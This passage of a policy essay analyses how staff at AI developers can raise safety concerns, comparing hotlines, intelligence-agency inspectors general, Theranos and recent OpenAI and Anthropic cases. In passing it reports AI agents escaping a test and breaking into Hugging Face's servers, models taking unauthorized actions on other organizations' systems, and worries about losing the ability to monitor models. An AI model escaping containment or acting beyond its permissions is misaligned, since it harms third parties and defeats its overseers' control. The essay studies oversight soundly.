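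Non-concurrence should therefore transfer better than the differing professional opinion, because the objection comes before the decision. Anthropic already has part of such a process. Under the RSP, it asks staff to comment on each draft Risk Report. The comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's public purpose. At least 200 employees must receive the final, unredacted report. But Anthropic does not promise to answer each objection in writing, and the RSP gives staff no right to have an objection reconsidered by someone outside the decision-making chain.

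The trust could provide that outside review. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, though it did not request one for the August report. If a set number of employees could trigger a review by formally objecting, a disputed judgment would reach independent experts without anyone having to allege misconduct.

Such a right would be most useful when a company changes its rules. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) expects that if a model technically crossed a developer's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would rewrite the threshold or find another way around it. Before the 2026 revisions, Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker. It now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may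 give attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. The change may well be justified, but an employee who disagrees with it has no breach to report. Under a non-concurrence process, the employee could have objected to the new wording before it took effect and received a written answer.

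## Reporting in organizations that keep secrets

AI developers keep many of their tests, training methods and release plans from most of their own employees, so fewer people see a problem. Staff can object to a draft risk report, for example, only if the company lets them read it. Those who do see a problem can't easily discuss it with colleagues or ask an outside expert. If they report it, outsiders can't check how the company handled the report.

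The effect of limiting who sees a problem depends on how many people still see it. Suppose each person who sees the results of a faulty test has a 1% chance of recognizing the fault and reporting it. If six people see the results, the chance of at least one report is 6%. If 200 people see them, the chance is 87%, so showing the results to thousands more could add at most 13 percentage points. The real benefit of a larger audience is probably smaller than in this example, because people often leave reporting to someone else, and most of the 200 would not be experts on the test.

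Discussing a concern with colleagues is especially useful when it rests on a disputed technical judgment. Suppose a fifth of a company's safety tests are flawed, and a competent engineer doubts 60% of flawed tests and 20% of sound ones. A test that one engineer doubts is then 43% likely to be flawed. If a colleague independently doubts it too, the probability rises to 69%. If the colleague has examined the test and has no doubts, the probability falls to 27%. An engineer who may not discuss the test is left with the 43% estimate, and could easily drop a valid concern or report a mistaken one.

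US intelligence agencies have had the same problems for much longer, and Congress has been trying since 1998 to create reporting channels that work despite secrecy.

### Inspectors general

An inspector general investigates waste, fraud and abuse inside a government agency and is legally independent of its managers. The larger intelligence agencies each have one. The Intelligence Community Inspector General can also look into programs across all 18 intelligence agencies and offices, which have about 120,000 employees, contractors and military personnel.

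The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) states that the office's hotline received 318 complaints in the six months to March 2026. About a third came from the general public. The office listed only 11 (3%) as anonymous, compared with 28.5% of the corporate reports that Stubben and Welch studied. Intelligence staff may trust the office to protect their names, or they may see little point in withholding them when so few people could know what they are reporting.

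GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2020), a review by Congress's auditor, covers six inspectors general in this field. They received 5,794 complaints over two years and opened 960 investigations, about one for every six complaints. If their agencies had about 120,000 people, that is roughly 2.4 complaints per 100 people a year. If a third of the complaints came from the public, excluding them would reduce the rate to 1.6, almost the same as the median for the organizations in NAVEX's data.

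So secrecy does not seem to stop people from using an official channel, but many of their complaints have nothing to do with secret programs. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's open investigations are mostly about alleged retaliation, employee misconduct and false timesheets.

Investigations were slow. Completed cases took an average of 113 to 410 days, depending on the office, and the 87 cases still open in August 2019 had lasted an average of 589 days. Four of the six offices aimed to finish within 180 days. The Defense Department's inspector general was also slow, exceeding the time limits in about 85% of its investigations into reprisals and senior officials' misconduct, according to GAO's *Whistleblower Protection* (2019).

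The Intelligence Community Inspector General has a legal right to see any relevant record, however secret, but it had "substantive delays" in getting information during the six months to March 2026. It has no technical access to most records outside the intelligence director's office, so it often has to ask the unit that holds them, and the people under investigation may run that unit. An investigator at an AI developer has the same problem if they have to ask the testing team for its own logs.

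### Reaching Congress

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) explains that the general law protecting federal whistleblowers excludes intelligence staff. A separate 1998 law lets them take a classified complaint to Congress about an "urgent concern". Urgent concerns include serious problems or deficiencies in an intelligence activity, so the complaint need not allege that anyone broke the law.

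The complaint goes first to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it meets the definition and appears credible. If it does both, the Director of National Intelligence must forward it to Congress's intelligence committees within seven days. If the complaint meets the definition but does not appear credible, the person who filed it can still take it to the committees, following the director's instructions on handling secret material. If it does not meet the definition, the process ends.

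Staff submitted seven complaints this way in the six months to March 2026, and none went to Congress. The inspector general decided that three were not urgent concerns and that two came from people ineligible to use the process. One person withdrew their complaint, and one case was still open.

In one of the rejected cases, the person had no firsthand knowledge of what the accused officials intended and no documents to support the claim. The inspector general received more evidence after the 14 days had passed. Secrecy makes such failures likely because someone who sees one part of a program can rarely prove what its leaders intended. An AI engineer who sees a worrying test result, but not the discussion that led managers to release the model, is in a similar position.

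In another complaint, made in May 2025, someone alleged that Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, had withheld classified information for political reasons. An acting inspector general found the claim not credible, according to Newser's *After 8 Months, Complaint About Gabbard Still Sits in Safe*. The person could still go to Congress, but needed handling instructions from Gabbard. Congressional leaders first saw the complaint on February 2, 2026. Three weeks later, Senator Warner's office (2026) wrote in a letter that the person apparently still had no instructions.

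Gabbard's office said that the secret material required a long review. The new inspector general also blamed a government shutdown and the change of leadership in his office, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. The complaint may well have been weak, and one of the senators who read it agreed with the earlier finding. But the public can't judge the allegation or the reasons for the delay, and even the whistleblower's lawyer said he had not seen the complaint. A company should not let an accused executive decide what a reporter may tell the board.

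### Findings of reprisal

The 1998 law set out how to complain but gave no specific protection against reprisal, according to another report by the Congressional Research Service (2019). Congress has since added protections, but inspectors still rarely find that reprisal took place.

The table combines the inspector general's figures with those of the Department of Justice (2026), which handles reprisal complaints from FBI staff. It also includes figures from a news article, *U.S. Intelligence Shuts Down Damning Report on Whistleblower Retaliation*, about a review that the inspector general's office abandoned shortly before finishing it.

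| Agencies and period | Reprisal complaints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Community Inspector General, six months to March 2026 | 6 investigations completed | 1 partly substantiated, 5 unsubstantiated |
| FBI staff, 2025 | 107 closed by the investigating offices | No findings of reprisal, 4 findings of no reprisal, 4 settlements, 2 withdrawals, 97 rejected on jurisdictional grounds |
| Six intelligence agencies, unpublished review | 190 examined, some still open | 1 decided for the whistleblower, after 742 days |

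These figures do not show how often reprisal happens. The Justice Department rejected 97 of the FBI complaints without deciding whether anyone had retaliated, and some of the settlements may have compensated people with good cases. Some people may also mistake ordinary discipline for retaliation. But an employee who saw these results would have good reason to doubt that the protections work. Judging by their case numbers, four of the inspector general's six investigations appear to have begun in 2023, so a complaint might succeed too late to save a career.

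### What intelligence agencies have that AI developers lack

Staff at intelligence agencies can lawfully disclose secrets to certain people outside management. An analyst can give an inspector general the full evidence without breaking a confidentiality rule, and the inspector general can demand more evidence. Congress can then question the agency. Staff who lose a reprisal case at their own agency can also request a review by an outside panel, although 28 requests were awaiting a decision in March 2026.

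This independence has limits, since the president has fired nearly 20 inspectors general, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). But an AI developer has no comparable office. Its hotline investigators work for the company, and its directors owe duties to it.

An AI engineer can report concerns to California's Attorney General or to the SEC, which had paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, according to Bullock and Arnold. Neither specializes in AI safety tests. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that insiders needed a list of government contacts who could understand their concerns and act on them, as UntoldMag reports.

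The outside evaluators that OpenAI is admitting to its offices are a partial substitute, because they have technical expertise and access to secret material. But their job is to assess models, and they have no legal duty to investigate an employee's complaint.

### Theranos

Theranos, a private blood-testing company in California, is a closer comparison than a spy agency. It claimed that its devices could run many tests on a few drops of blood from a finger, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, told staff that they were building something that would save lives. The company kept its teams apart and treated the devices as trade secrets.

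Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, two young laboratory employees at Theranos, saw its devices fail quality checks. Cheung raised the failures with managers. Shultz wrote to New York State's laboratory regulators under a false name and described how the company handled a required accuracy check. They replied that it sounded like cheating. In April 2014 he emailed Holmes about failed checks and misleading data. Her deputy, Sunny Balwani, replied scornfully, and Shultz resigned. Cheung left soon afterwards. The two also took their concerns to Shultz's grandfather, the former secretary of state George Shultz, who sat on the board, but he believed the company.

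Both then spoke to John Carreyrou, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, and Theranos's lawyers threatened to sue them. Shultz's parents spent more than $400,000 on his legal costs. In September 2015 Cheung wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Its inspectors found problems that put patients in immediate danger, and Theranos later voided two years of results from its devices. A jury convicted Holmes in 2022 of defrauding investors.

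The Theranos case is good evidence that a secretive company can dismiss correct technical concerns, even when the employee raising them has a relative on the board. It also suggests that outside advice helps, since Shultz got an expert opinion without naming his employer. He and Cheung could also check their observations against each other's.

But one case cannot show how often any of this happens. Theranos is famous because the doubters were right, and few people would remember a case in which staff went to the press with mistaken doubts about a product that worked. The technical questions at Theranos were also easier to settle than many at AI developers. A laboratory can run the same blood through a standard machine and compare the results, and federal inspectors had written standards to apply. Inspectors have no equivalent way to check whether a test for dangerous AI capabilities missed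 something.

### Confidentiality agreements and the SEC

Bullock and Arnold note that technology companies often write confidentiality agreements so broadly that they appear to forbid reports to the government. SEC Rule 21F-17 prohibits anyone from impeding a person who wants to tell the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made departing staff give up whistleblower awards.

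In July 2024, insiders asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's confidentiality agreements. They alleged that the agreements made staff give up any right to a whistleblower award and get permission before approaching regulators. OpenAI denied requiring permission. The SEC does not usually confirm investigations, and it does not appear to have announced any penalty against OpenAI. The only visible result was the policy on raising concerns that the company published that October, and public anger over equity may also have prompted it.

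The rule gives limited help with model safety. It protects an engineer who tells the SEC that the company misled investors about a test, but not one who shows the test to an outside biologist. Its usefulness also depends on enforcement. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, notes that the current administration has generally reduced enforcement and put less emphasis on whistleblower awards, although the SEC has signaled an interest in AI.

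In its RSP, Anthropic makes a broader promise not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. If a contract contains a non-disparagement clause, staff can reveal that it exists. They still have a duty to keep secrets, so a former employee could publicly call a release reckless but might not be free to publish the test results needed to persuade others.

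### Who can see what inside an AI developer

AI developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A thief who copied a model's weights could run the model without its safeguards. A detailed account of how a model helped with a biological weapon could help someone build such a weapon. Anthropic also lists legal duties, trade secrets and people's privacy as reasons to remove material from its published risk reports.

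In October 2024, Anthropic described plans for several clearance levels, with access to sensitive data based on a person's role. It wanted to limit the damage from an attack and reduce the risk from its own staff. These controls would also limit how many people could notice a bad decision.

Since July 2026, Anthropic has required that at least 200 employees receive each unredacted risk report. Under the previous, stronger rule, all staff with regular clearance received the full report. Those staff now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explains that some information relevant to its risk assessment is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows.

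The rule is still valuable as a minimum. In September 2026, 200 people were about 4% of Anthropic's staff, but many more than the handful who might see a particular test result. If one of them anonymously reports that the public version leaves out something important, a random guess at who it was has a 0.5% chance of being right. But the number alone is not enough, because the RSP doesn't say who chooses the 200, and they will spot fewer problems if most of them helped write the report. They also can't spot evidence that the people who wrote it never saw.

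Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires the company to get an outside review when a public report covers models able to automate AI research and omits information that readers need. Together, the reviewers see every section, redacted only for legal reasons, and publish their view on whether the public redactions were reasonable. They must keep confidential details secret but can otherwise criticize the company. The reviewers are the closest thing in the RSP to a recipient with a security clearance, but the policy gives staff no way to bring them complaints.

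Monitoring may make anonymity harder to keep. Anthropic plans to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for problems, including "concerning behavior by insiders". An investigator could use the logs to check exactly which tests the company ran without help from the testing team, but a manager could also find the few people who opened a result the day before someone reported it. The company could reduce this risk by denying log access to managers involved in a case and recording every search.

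### Outside advice

An engineer who can't discuss a doubt at work may want to ask someone outside. AIWI launched a service for this, Third Opinion, in late 2024. Its founder, Karl Koch, explains how the service works in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. The engineer contacts AIWI anonymously through Tor, a browser that hides a user's location, and does not have to name an employer or share confidential information. The engineer and AIWI then phrase a question and choose independent experts together. AIWI sends the experts the question and passes back their answers. If the engineer is still worried, AIWI can arrange free legal advice.

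This should work well for general questions, such as whether a certain kind of test can detect a given ability. Shultz asked the New York regulators a question of this kind. It works less well if the answer depends on the details of a secret test, for the same reason that Anthropic's request to omit technical details can weaken a report.

Psst, another nonprofit, lets people deposit information and get help before they decide whether to become whistleblowers. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes it as a response to insiders often waiting for a colleague to come forward first. The former Uber executive Mark MacGann, for example, waited many months. If two engineers separately deposited the same concern, a service like this could tell each that someone else shared it, which secrecy might have kept them from learning at work.

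Neither service seems to have published figures on how many AI employees use it, but the number is probably small. In early results from AIWI's survey of insiders, over 90% of respondents could not name any organization that supports whistleblowers. About half doubted they could tell whether something they had seen was a serious concern, and none was confident that regulators would understand it. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey may be unusually worried, but that should make them more likely than their colleagues to have heard of such groups.

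A low number would not show that the services are failing. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, guesses that only a few dozen people in the world will seriously consider raising an alarm about frontier AI over the next few years. More people may be talking to reporters than his guess suggests. The AI Whistleblower Initiative counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders anonymously raised AI safety concerns through journalists. An expert who hears a concern before a journalist publishes it may be able to tell the insider if it is mistaken.

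## Cases of staff raising concerns at AI developers

Since 2023, people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have raised safety concerns and then resigned, lost their jobs or appealed to the public. The table compares eight such cases. It lists the first channel each person is publicly known to have used, although many of them probably spoke to colleagues earlier.

| Case | Concern | First known channel | What followed | Company's account |
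|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2023–24 | Weak security against theft by foreign states | Internal memo, later sent to board members | Formal warning, then dismissal | It fired him for leaking, not for the memo |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Products took priority over safety | Arguments with OpenAI's leaders | Resignation | Its chief executive agreed that it had more to do |
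| Right to Warn letter, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 2024 | No safe way to report AI risks | Open letter | OpenAI published its reporting policy four months later | OpenAI pointed to its existing hotline |
| Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI, 2026 | A planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT | Objections inside the company | Dismissal in January | It fired her for sex discrimination, which she denies |
| Employees' letter, several developers, July 2026 | The pace of automated AI development | Open letter | Pauses in some training | OpenAI and Anthropic were also investigating misbehavior by their models |
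| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | A race to build superintelligence | Public resignation | Calls in Congress for new rules | Its chief executive argued the same week for a slower pace |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | Loss of the ability to monitor models | Ordinary work with colleagues and outside groups | Dismissal around October 1 | They broke rules on sensitive information |
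| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | A culture of trial and error | Magazine essay | Resignation | It keeps improving its safeguards |

As far as the public knows, none of the people in these eight cases started with a hotline, and none mainly alleged that a company had broken the law or its own safety framework. The cases therefore provide no evidence about how hotline investigators treat reports of noncompliance.

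### Dismissals over confidential information

Aschenbrenner worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control very capable models. By his own account, he showed his security memo to colleagues and some company leaders in 2023, then sent it to board members after a serious security incident. The company's HR department gave him a formal warning for going to the board. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a document about preparing for future AI risks, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing sensitive details. He also says OpenAI told him that the memo was why it fired him instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

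Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three researchers OpenAI fired in 2026, give a similar account. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, while it investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, says that they acted within the norms of the time and that the company was still writing the relevant rules during the investigation. Balesni says he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

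Wang's case was different. According to the letter, she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove her access when she asked. The letter says she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes. The three also deny leaking to the press and say OpenAI never asked them about a board memo mentioned in rumors about the firings.

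OpenAI first said an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. After they published their letter, it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Companies often have legal reasons to say little about why they dismissed someone. But without knowing what the three shared and which rules applied, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was enforcing a reasonable policy or using it as an excuse.

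The timing of a dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation. If a company dismisses 3% of its staff each year for unrelated reasons, and 400 of its employees have voiced safety worries in public, it would dismiss about 12 of them in a year without retaliating against anyone. The same caution applies to the firing of Beiermeister, who led OpenAI's product policy team. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that, before OpenAI fired her, she had opposed the adult mode, partly because she doubted that the company could keep sexual content away from teenagers. OpenAI says her departure had nothing to do with any issue she raised, and the public evidence can't settle whether it did.

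The October dismissals are better evidence of a link with safety work. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he heard that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organizations (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). If both accounts are accurate, contact with outside experts was at least part of the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI could still have had good reason to dismiss them, because an employee can share more with an evaluator than the job requires.

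California's SB 53 would probably not have protected these conversations, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of the company.

Even justified firings can frighten the remaining staff. Suppose an engineer expects a benefit of 30 from reporting a concern and, before any firings, sees a 10% chance of retaliation with a harm of 200. The expected harm is 20, so reporting is worthwhile. After colleagues are fired, the engineer thinks the firings are equally likely to have been fair or to have been punishment for safety work. The engineer would still put the chance of retaliation at 10% if they were fair, but at 30% if they were punishment. The average is 20%, which raises the expected harm to 40, more than the benefit, and the engineer keeps quiet. OpenAI could reduce this effect by letting an independent lawyer review the evidence and publish a conclusion. Korbak and colleagues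 ask for a simpler measure, clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organizations.

They also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, and in November the company announced the first such assessments. The letter may have helped, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly backed the idea on September 12, before the firings.

### Resignations over a company's direction

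Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media on September 7. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because no rival would be as careful.

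Two Anthropic safety team leads then publicly supported parts of his account. Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, speaking for himself, wrote that more senior staff were more worried. Their posts show that some people at Anthropic felt able to criticize the industry under their own names. But both are senior, and their views were close to those of their chief executive, Dario Amodei. He said in the same week that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). A junior engineer who wanted to criticize a particular test might feel much less free.

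BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that US lawmakers responded to Coxon's warning by calling for new rules. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of New York's city council invited him to testify in October.

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic*, he argued that AI developers should operate like nuclear plants. He thinks OpenAI's approach of releasing systems, looking for problems and improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He resigned within days of the three dismissals,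 though Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and the dismissals.

OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it had paused training on the most advanced ones until it had more safeguards, according to 630 KHOW's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026).

Fortune (2024) reports that Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time". This is the clearest sign in the three resignations that someone raised concerns internally before leaving. Coxon and Robinson may also have done so, but the reports of their departures do not describe it.

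Coxon, Robinson and Leike were objecting to a company's strategy rather than a single event, so a hotline investigator could do little with their concerns. Even a technical panel like the NRC's would struggle, because experts who agreed about what a model could do might still disagree about how fast a company should build the next one. Only the chief executive or the board can change a strategy, so a useful channel would have to bring such objections to them and require an answer.

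### Concerns that changed a decision

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some training, which Nolan describes as partly a response to staff concerns. Another strong reason was that the companies wanted to find out why their models had taken unauthorized actions on other organizations' systems. The pauses are evidence that collective pressure may help, but it is unknown how long they would have lasted without it.

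Signing with many others also makes retaliation harder, because a company can quietly dismiss one critic but would have trouble replacing hundreds of employees. Korbak and colleagues mention a petition called Pacing the Frontier, apparently the same letter, which 394 OpenAI employees signed.

The Right to Warn letter had only 13 signatories, six of whom withheld their names. From AIWI's list, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind appears to be the only named signatory who still worked there or at OpenAI. The letter asked companies not to punish criticism about risk, and to create an anonymous process through which staff could reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organization. It also asked them to tolerate public disclosure if other routes failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline for staff and a safety committee. SB 53 has since required the largest developers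 to provide an anonymous internal channel, but no independent organization receives those reports. AIWI notes that the letter's direct effect on the law is unknown.

OpenAI also postponed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model did not meet the company's standards, according to 630 KHOW. This suggests that a senior manager's safety judgment can delay a launch at OpenAI. But judging models was Jain's job, so the decision is little evidence of what happens when a junior engineer disagrees with a senior manager.

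### AIWI's collection of cases

AIWI has published the largest collection of cases from AI and technology companies. It reviewed more than 70 cases and chose 22. Six of these have named whistleblowers, and the other 16 involve people who spoke anonymously to journalists.

Only one of the six named cases, Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal of OpenAI's exit terms, is about a company that mainly builds frontier models. The others are Frances Haugen's disclosures about harm from Facebook's products, Jack Poulson's objection to a censored search engine at Google, Lukasz Krupski's safety reports at Tesla, Shane Jones's warnings about a Microsoft image generator, and Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google over her research. These five are useful examples of how large technology companies treat critics, but poor evidence about tests for dangerous capabilities.

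According to AIWI, all six cases led to some change at the company. For example, Google dropped the search engine, and Microsoft added safety features to its image generator without withdrawing it. But a case in which nothing changed would attract less attention and so be less likely to appear on such a list. Results for the staff themselves were mixed. Three of the six founded organizations, and one still works for the same employer. Krupski won two lawsuits and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed.

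The anonymous cases are closer to the concerns that a frontier developer's hotline might receive. In April 2025, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut the time for safety evaluations from months to days and had tested earlier versions of models instead of the versions it released. An investigator could use the company's records to check both claims, but not to determine whether a few days were enough.

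In February 2026, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team was using a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. The tool had access to staff messages, emails and documents, and compared them with news articles to identify who could have seen the leaked information. A company has good reasons to look for people who leak trade secrets, but the same tool could help narrow down who made an anonymous hotline report. Employees would have to trust managers not to use it that way.

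OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, although the Future of Life Institute rates xAI's reporting policy much lower than OpenAI's. The similar counts are almost no evidence that good policies fail to help, because the companies differ in size and a famous company attracts more reporters. The cases also differ in scale, and more than 30 xAI workers contributed to one about the company's Grok model producing child sexual abuse material.

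AIWI campaigns as well as doing research. It presses companies to publish their reporting policies, is building a coalition against federal limits on state AI laws, and helps insiders find lawyers. Its founder, Karl Koch, co-wrote the article that used the October firings to argue against letting AI companies police themselves. AIWI says it did not ask the companies to confirm or correct its case studies. The collection is therefore more reliable as a record of what whistleblowers allege than as an account of what happened.

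AIWI's conversations with insiders, however, left it with a fairly good impression of at least one company's system, even though many of the insiders expressed distrust. AIWI has not published how many people it interviewed or how it found them.

AIWI's survey should be more systematic. AIWI developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. Some are questions that only staff at these companies should be able to answer, which helps exclude impostors. But respondents can skip any question, including which company they work for, and AIWI does not plan to compare companies. The results may therefore show common reasons for silence across the industry, but not how well any one developer handles concerns.

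### Thirty whistleblowers from other fields

Comparison with older whistleblowing cases suggests which features of the AI cases are unusual. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 people randomly sampled from two public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, and about three quarters come from the United States.

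| Finding | Share of the 30 cases |
|---|---|
| Sought anonymity | 13% |
| Reported internally first | 50% |
| Ended by reporting externally | at least 83% |
| Suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Lost their job unfairly | 20–30% |
| Whistleblowing harmed their career | 43–57% |
| Whistleblowing helped their career | 17–30% |

The ranges reflect missing information. The lower figure for retaliation, for example, would be correct if nobody suffered it in the unclear cases, and the higher figure would be correct if everyone did.

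The 13% is a poor estimate of how many people at AI developers would report anonymously. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and with so few cases the true share among notable whistleblowers could easily be anywhere from 4% to 31%. Beri and Baker also think their lists include too few anonymous cases, because a named person makes a better news story. In AIWI's collection, 16 of 22 cases (73%) are anonymous. The two figures probably differ mainly because the two groups looked for cases in different ways.

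AIWI concluded that anonymous disclosures were far outpacing public ones. That fairly described its cases up to February 2026, but Coxon, Robinson and the three fired researchers have since spoken under their own names.

The share who went to their employer first also varies by source. It was 50% in Beri and Baker's cases, 75% among successful SEC whistleblowers, and 100% in AIWI's six named cases. If the true share were 50%, the chance of finding six out of six would be 1.6%, so luck is an unlikely explanation. AIWI may have counted informal conversations that news reports about older cases left out. A fifth of the older cases also involved intelligence work, where staff may have had more reason to distrust internal channels.

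Two other results are relevant to loyalty and secrecy. Worry about harming the organization had discouraged only two of the 30 whistleblowers, while social pressure had discouraged at least 14. The first figure may understate the effect of loyalty, because people who stayed silent out of loyalty never became whistleblowers. At least 90% of the 30 understood the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing. AI engineers who see only part of a project will often know less.

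### Why the cases give no failure rate

Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample includes only people who succeeded in getting information out. The AI cases have the same problem. If an engineer questions a test and a manager fixes it the next day, the press doesn't report it. The number of public cases depends on how many concerns staff raise, how many of those the company fails to settle, and how many of the unsettled ones staff then make public.

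In the table's example, one person in five goes public after the company fails to settle their concern.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns raised in a year | 200 | 20 |
| Settled internally | 190 | 10 |
| Not settled | 10 | 10 |
| Public cases | 2 | 2 |
| Share not settled | 5% | 50% |

The two companies look identical to outsiders, although B fails ten times as often. A third company whose staff were too frightened to raise concerns would have no public cases, so it would look better than both.

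Anthropic told METR that it had received no noncompliance reports about sabotage, but this statement leaves out informal concerns, so it doesn't show how many concerns staff raised. The larger number of cases at OpenAI could mean that it handles concerns worse than Anthropic, or that it has more critics who are willing to speak or more journalists looking for them.

Companies could also give a misleading picture by publicizing only their successes. A list of concerns that changed a decision would be welcome, but it would be as selective as AIWI's collection unless the company also reported how many concerns did not.

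The cases can still establish that something is possible. One confirmed example is enough to show that a safety judgment can delay a release.

### How the cases relate to the five differences

Secrecy has the clearest effect in these cases. OpenAI cited the handling of confidential information when it dismissed Aschenbrenner and the three researchers, and all but Wang describe sharing material or working with outsiders on safety. Whoever is right about the details, an AI researcher can lose their job for seeking an expert opinion outside the company.

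Experts also often disagreed in these cases, but mostly about strategy. Aschenbrenner's security memo comes closest to a specific technical judgment that someone raised with more senior people. None of the public accounts describes an independent panel that examined the evidence and gave reasons, so the cases do not show whether a formal dissent procedure would work better.

Commitment to a developer's mission could plausibly make staff more or less likely to raise concerns. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, and they addressed their letter to its safety committees even after the company fired them. Coxon, by contrast, says Anthropic's staff keep building dangerous systems because they trust themselves more than their rivals. The record includes only people who spoke up, so it cannot show how often commitment keeps staff silent.

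There is almost no evidence on how equity affects internal reporting, since Kokotajlo's dispute was about the terms of leaving. Coxon resigned about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, but he does not appear to have said how much unvested stock he gave up. People who kept quiet to protect their stock would also have good reason not to admit it.

No public case shows what a manager did after receiving an anonymous hotline report that only a handful of people could have written. Aschenbrenner signed his memo, the three researchers worked openly, and the insiders who spoke anonymously went to journalists. OpenAI's search for leakers shows only that a developer may have the means to identify a source.
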